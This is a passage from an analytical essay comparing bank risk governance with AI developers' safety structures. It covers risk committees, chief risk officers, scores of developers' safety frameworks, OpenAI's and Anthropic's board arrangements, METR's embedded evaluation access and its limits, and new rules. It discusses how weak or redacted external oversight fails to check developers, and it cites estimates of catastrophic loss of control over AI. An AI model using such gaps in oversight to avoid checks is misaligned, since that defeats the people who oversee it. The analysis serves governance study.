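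That conclusion relies on chairs' descriptions of their own work, and one of their answers is evidence against it. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated how often the committee disagreed with management on risk policy at 1.7 on average. Management may have anticipated the committee's objections and dealt with them first, or the committee may have had few. The chairs also estimated that regulatory matters took up an average of 54% of their meeting time. Some of that time surely went to real risks that regulators had noticed. But a committee that spends half its meeting time preparing for inspections or dealing with their results has less time to look for risks that regulators have missed.

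### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had $212 billion in assets and no CRO for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive. Its securities lost value as interest rates rose. Because a high proportion of its deposits were uninsured, customers who doubted the bank had good reason to withdraw their money before others did, which led to a bank run.

Bankers know that existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise and that uninsured depositors are quick to leave. The two dangers were much worse together, because a bank can often wait for its bonds to mature and get its money back, but not if depositors want theirs first. The people who manage a bank's investments and those who look after its depositors may each see only half of such a problem. A large part of a CRO's job is to put the two halves together for the directors.

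It is still hard to say how much the vacancy mattered. The directors could have asked about interest rates without a CRO to prompt them. A bank that goes months without a CRO may also be careless about risk in other ways, in which case filling the post would not have fixed the wider problem.

The bank did have a risk committee, as did Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which also failed in 2023. Richard Cassin finds this alarming and suggests that the other directors probably deferred to the committees, according to a summary of his article in Today's General Counsel, *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023). British accountants had warned Walker of much the same thing in 2009, and Stulz and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of having a committee.

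The three failures are weaker evidence against risk committees than they look. Since 2014, over 90% of large American banks have had one, so almost any large bank that fails will have one too. Hardly any large banks without committees are left to compare them with, which makes it hard to tell whether committees help. The same goes for JPMorgan Chase, which had both a risk committee and a CRO when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out. These cases do show that having the right posts and committees is not enough.

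### Criticisms of the three lines

Critics of the three lines have explanations for such failures. Schuett summarizes four weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto identified in 2015:

- The first line often earns more by taking risks than by reducing them.
- The second line is often too close to the people who make the profits, and may come to share their attitude to risk.
- The second line often lacks the skills to challenge the first.
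- Internal audit is only as good as the individual auditors, whose knowledge may be inadequate.

If Pernell and colleagues are right about CROs and derivatives, they have documented an extreme case of the second weakness, in which nobody had to pressure the risk managers because they already shared the traders' aims.

Other critics say that the scheme gives a false sense of security. Davies and Zhivitskaya write that "when there are several people in charge – no one really is". A trader may take a chance because he expects the risk department to catch any mistake, while the risk department expects the auditors to catch it. Zhivitskaya also says that risk managers may not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Directors have the same problem with management, and adding a risk department does not solve it unless the department has direct access to the data. Some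 critics also complain that the extra layers are bureaucratic and expensive.

Arndorfer and Minto proposed that supervisory authorities and external auditors serve as a fourth line for financial institutions and work closely with internal audit. This might help with the second line's lack of independence, because outsiders do not depend on the bank's executives for their jobs. But banks already have supervisors and external auditors, as did the banks that failed in 2023, so the main change would be closer work with internal audit. Davies and Zhivitskaya report objections that more lines would make the scheme too complicated and that neither banks nor regulators want to restructure it. The second objection is about convenience and does not address whether a fourth line would reduce risk.

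Schuett takes the criticisms seriously but does not think they discredit the scheme. He argues that whether it reduces risk probably depends most on how a company implements it, so AI companies should ask how to implement it effectively, not whether it is effective. That is reasonable advice for a company that has already decided to adopt the three lines, but as a defense of the scheme it can become impossible to refute. A defender can credit the three lines whenever a bank that has them survives and blame poor implementation whenever one fails, citing Silicon Valley Bank's missing CRO as proof.

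The claim can be tested once someone defines good implementation in advance. Ellul and Yerramilli did roughly this by scoring banks on their 2006 risk functions and then looking at how the banks fared in the crisis. Their results support Schuett's view, and the findings on reporting lines and expert committees support it more weakly. But the features that matter most to the critics rarely appear in an annual report. An outsider cannot easily see whether risk managers understand the trades they review, or how often they have changed a trader's mind. Bank supervisors, who can read committee minutes and question staff, could rate the quality of challenge at each bank every year and check after the next crisis whether the banks with high ratings lost less.

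## What carries over to AI developers, and what they have adopted

The best public evidence of how far AI developers have adopted the bank model comes from their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it never mentioned the subject and 100% if its treatment of the subject was exemplary. One researcher scored the criteria on risk governance, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

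The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic had the highest score, 49%, and Cohere the lowest, 7%.

| Part of the bank model | Highest score | Developers scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 9 of 12 |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 8 of 12 |
| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | 10 of 12 |
| Central risk team | NVIDIA, 50% | 10 of 12 |
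| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 9 of 12 |

No developer had a central team that coordinated all its AI risk management, as a CRO's department does at a bank. NVIDIA came closest because its framework mentions such teams, but it doesn't spell out their roles. Only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had a formal management risk committee, which is different from a board risk committee. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, so G42's high scores deserve some caution.

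Seven of the twelve developers, including Amazon and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit, which means that their frameworks give internal auditors no part in managing AI risk. These developers may still have internal auditors, as most big technology companies do. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies promised, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its promises. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

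A developer that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between the median score and this best-of-peers score was wider for governance than for any other part of risk management. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow governance practices from banks and other industries but have not, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. This is encouraging for Schuett's proposal if the borrowed practices work outside a bank.

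In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had scored. The new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, so its internal auditors would have one fewer commitment to check. The company explained its reasons at length. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised to have a board committee oversee their safety controls.

### Whose losses count

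A bank that lends badly loses its own money first, so a risk committee that protects the bank also gives its depositors some protection. An AI developer may lose very little when its model harms somebody else. For example, if a terrorist used a model to plan an attack, investigators might never learn which model it was. A risk committee copied from a bank's would ask whether the developer could survive its own losses, but Schuett wants the committee to ask about losses to society.

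OpenAI has gone furthest in changing whom the committee serves. The Safety and Security Committee it set up in May 2024 could at first only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired the committee and led it with Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The retired general Paul Nakasone joined in June. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy experts also had seats, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. The committee therefore included many of the people whose decisions it was supposed to question. A large European bank could not put its chief executive on its risk committee, which may include only directors without executive duties.

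The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general that gave the committee much stronger powers. It can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

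For OpenAI, that settles the question Schuett's proposal left open. In the fictional case of the model that scored 52% and 63%, a committee with these powers could stop the release without first deciding which score was right. But it would have to hear about the dispute in time. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The company's framework also lets OpenAI's leaders decide without the group's participation.

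In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from model evaluations and from anything to do with OpenAI. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices. Expertise seemed to help banks' voluntary risk committees, so appointing an outspoken specialist is a good sign.

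Placing the committee in a nonprofit only partly settles whose losses count. The foundation has a charitable purpose and can appoint and remove every director of the company. But it also owns 26% of the company, so it gains when the company's value rises. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Taylor chairs both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter and Christiano are better placed to resist, since Christiano attends the company's board only as a nonvoting observer.

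### Limits that directors can check

Bank directors can set a loss limit in dollars and later compare it with the bank's actual losses. A large bank makes thousands of loans, and some borrowers default every year, so the bank can test its forecasts regularly. Data on rare disasters are much poorer, as the financial crisis showed, but directors still know what the limit means.

An AI developer's limits usually concern what a model can do, and nobody has good data on how much harm a given capability will cause. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Google DeepMind's limits became vaguer between versions. One threshold originally referred to AI speeding up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".

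Even a numerical limit can be hard to apply. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

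Anthropic's figure of 1.97 was below the limit of two, but its uncertainty was larger than the 0.03 gap. If a bank had a limit of $1 billion and an exposure of $985 million, a good CRO would show the directors the exposure and tell them how fast it was growing, even though the bank was within its limit.

METR has run into the same difficulty more than once. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, which leaves open whether the risk was low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very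 unsure about it.

A CRO in this position could tell the directors everything the company knew and still not answer their question. Directors at an AI developer will therefore have to rely on judgement more than bank directors do, which makes technical expertise on the committee more important. Internal auditors cannot supply the missing data, but they can check whether staff chose the convenient interpretation.

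### A second line that can object

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was the closest equivalent to a CRO at any of the twelve developers. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, the officer approved decisions to train or deploy models and oversaw how the company carried out the policy, including whether the work had enough resources. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board.

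Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's responsible scaling officer belonged to the first line or the second. Hearing complaints and overseeing compliance are second-line work, but approving a release looks more like first-line work. If a model the officer had approved turned out to be dangerous, the directors would be asking the officer to criticize a decision the officer had helped make. Anthropic could follow the banks whose CROs can veto loans but not approve them. The chief executive would then approve releases, and the officer would have to give the board reasons for any objection.

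The officer would also need people who can test the researchers' claims. Anthropic scored only 25% on having a function that challenges management, because it sought comments from inside and outside the company but had no standing group to do this. OpenAI has such a group, its Safety Advisory Group, but scored 0% on having an executive risk officer. A bank's risk department is supposed to have both the officer and the group, and each company had only one of them.

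### Evaluators and bank examiners

Banks also have a supervisor who can step in when their directors fail. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer embed outside evaluators among its staff, and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic compared this to the resident examiners regulators place in the largest banks.

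METR's access to Anthropic seems unusually deep. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

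The law gives bank examiners access that the bank cannot withdraw. The examiner's agency can order a bank to raise capital or give up a line of business, fine it, or remove its executives. METR has none of these powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The details Anthropic announced after Gyges wrote do not give METR any power to stop Anthropic from doing something.

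METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners mostly cannot. But examiners can usually act on their findings directly, while METR has to persuade somebody else to act, so redactions weaken it more than secrecy weakens an examiner. In its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This may well be a good reason, since publishing the methods could increase the risk that METR was assessing, but it left outsiders with little means of checking METR's conclusions.

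METR's position is closer to an external auditor's than to a supervisor's. Like METR, an auditor cannot give the company orders, but the directors can ask for the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. If Anthropic's directors received METR's unredacted findings, they would have an independent check on what management told them, without the evidence having to leave the company. They could also act on the findings if they had real power over the executives.

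### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. At most companies that would let them choose the whole board, but at Anthropic they choose only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, chooses the other four. The trust's power comes from a special class of shares (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

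Anthropic's directors also have some legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit, because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Delaware law lets directors of such a company balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

Suppose the founders want to release a model but the four directors the trust appointed want to wait. Those four can outvote the other three, and the founders cannot use their shares to replace them. Directors usually have a weaker position in a founder-controlled company. Changing the structure would also require several parties to agree.

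However, the four can vote only on decisions that come before the board. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for the company to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision, and the trust received the decision and the supporting report before the release. Frazier also called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees, some of whom the founders helped to select.

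Having the votes is also not always enough to restrain a chief executive. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Anthropic's trust can protect directors' seats, but it cannot stop staff from threatening to leave. Bank directors who want to restrain a popular chief executive can at least hope that their supervisor will back them.

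American listing rules require listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, so Anthropic's internal auditors would have a board committee to report to. No similar rule requires companies outside the financial industry to have a risk committee.

### What the new rules require

The European Union comes closest to asking for what Schuett proposed. Its AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice, and that signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria.

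The code's safety and security chapter, published in 2025, commits signatories to allocating responsibility for systemic risks. They must define who owns these risks (the first line), who supports and monitors the work of managing them (the second), who provides assurance that this work is adequate (the third), and who oversees the whole process. Under the code, a company meets this commitment if it assigns oversight to a board committee, support and monitoring to an executive such as a CRO, and assurance to someone such as a chief audit executive with an internal audit team. The executive in the CRO's role must not also run research or product development, so an officer like Anthropic's would qualify only if they did not run research.

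None of this requires developers to appoint a CRO. The AI Act's duties apply to every developer it covers, but signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory may allocate the responsibilities in another way that suits its organization.

California's SB 53 prescribes less but can give a company's own promises legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A developer that wrote a board risk committee into its framework and never appointed one might be fined. The risk of fines also gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little as they can.

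The promise that six companies made in September 2026 is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it alongside President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment
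- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

This is a big step for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, four signatories that had each scored 10% or less on board oversight nine months earlier. Sending every report to one committee also keeps the CRO's warnings together with the auditors', which Schuett's version splits.

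However, the accord seems to leave out most of the second line. Its internal team resembles internal audit because it tests whether controls work, and Mascellino mentions no CRO or risk department whose job is to object before a release. A company could implement all four layers and still let the people who built a model decide whether to release it.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also lists self-policing among the accord's terms. A signatory that never set up the promised committee would not be breaking the law by that alone. If it had copied the promise into its safety framework, however, California might be able to enforce it.
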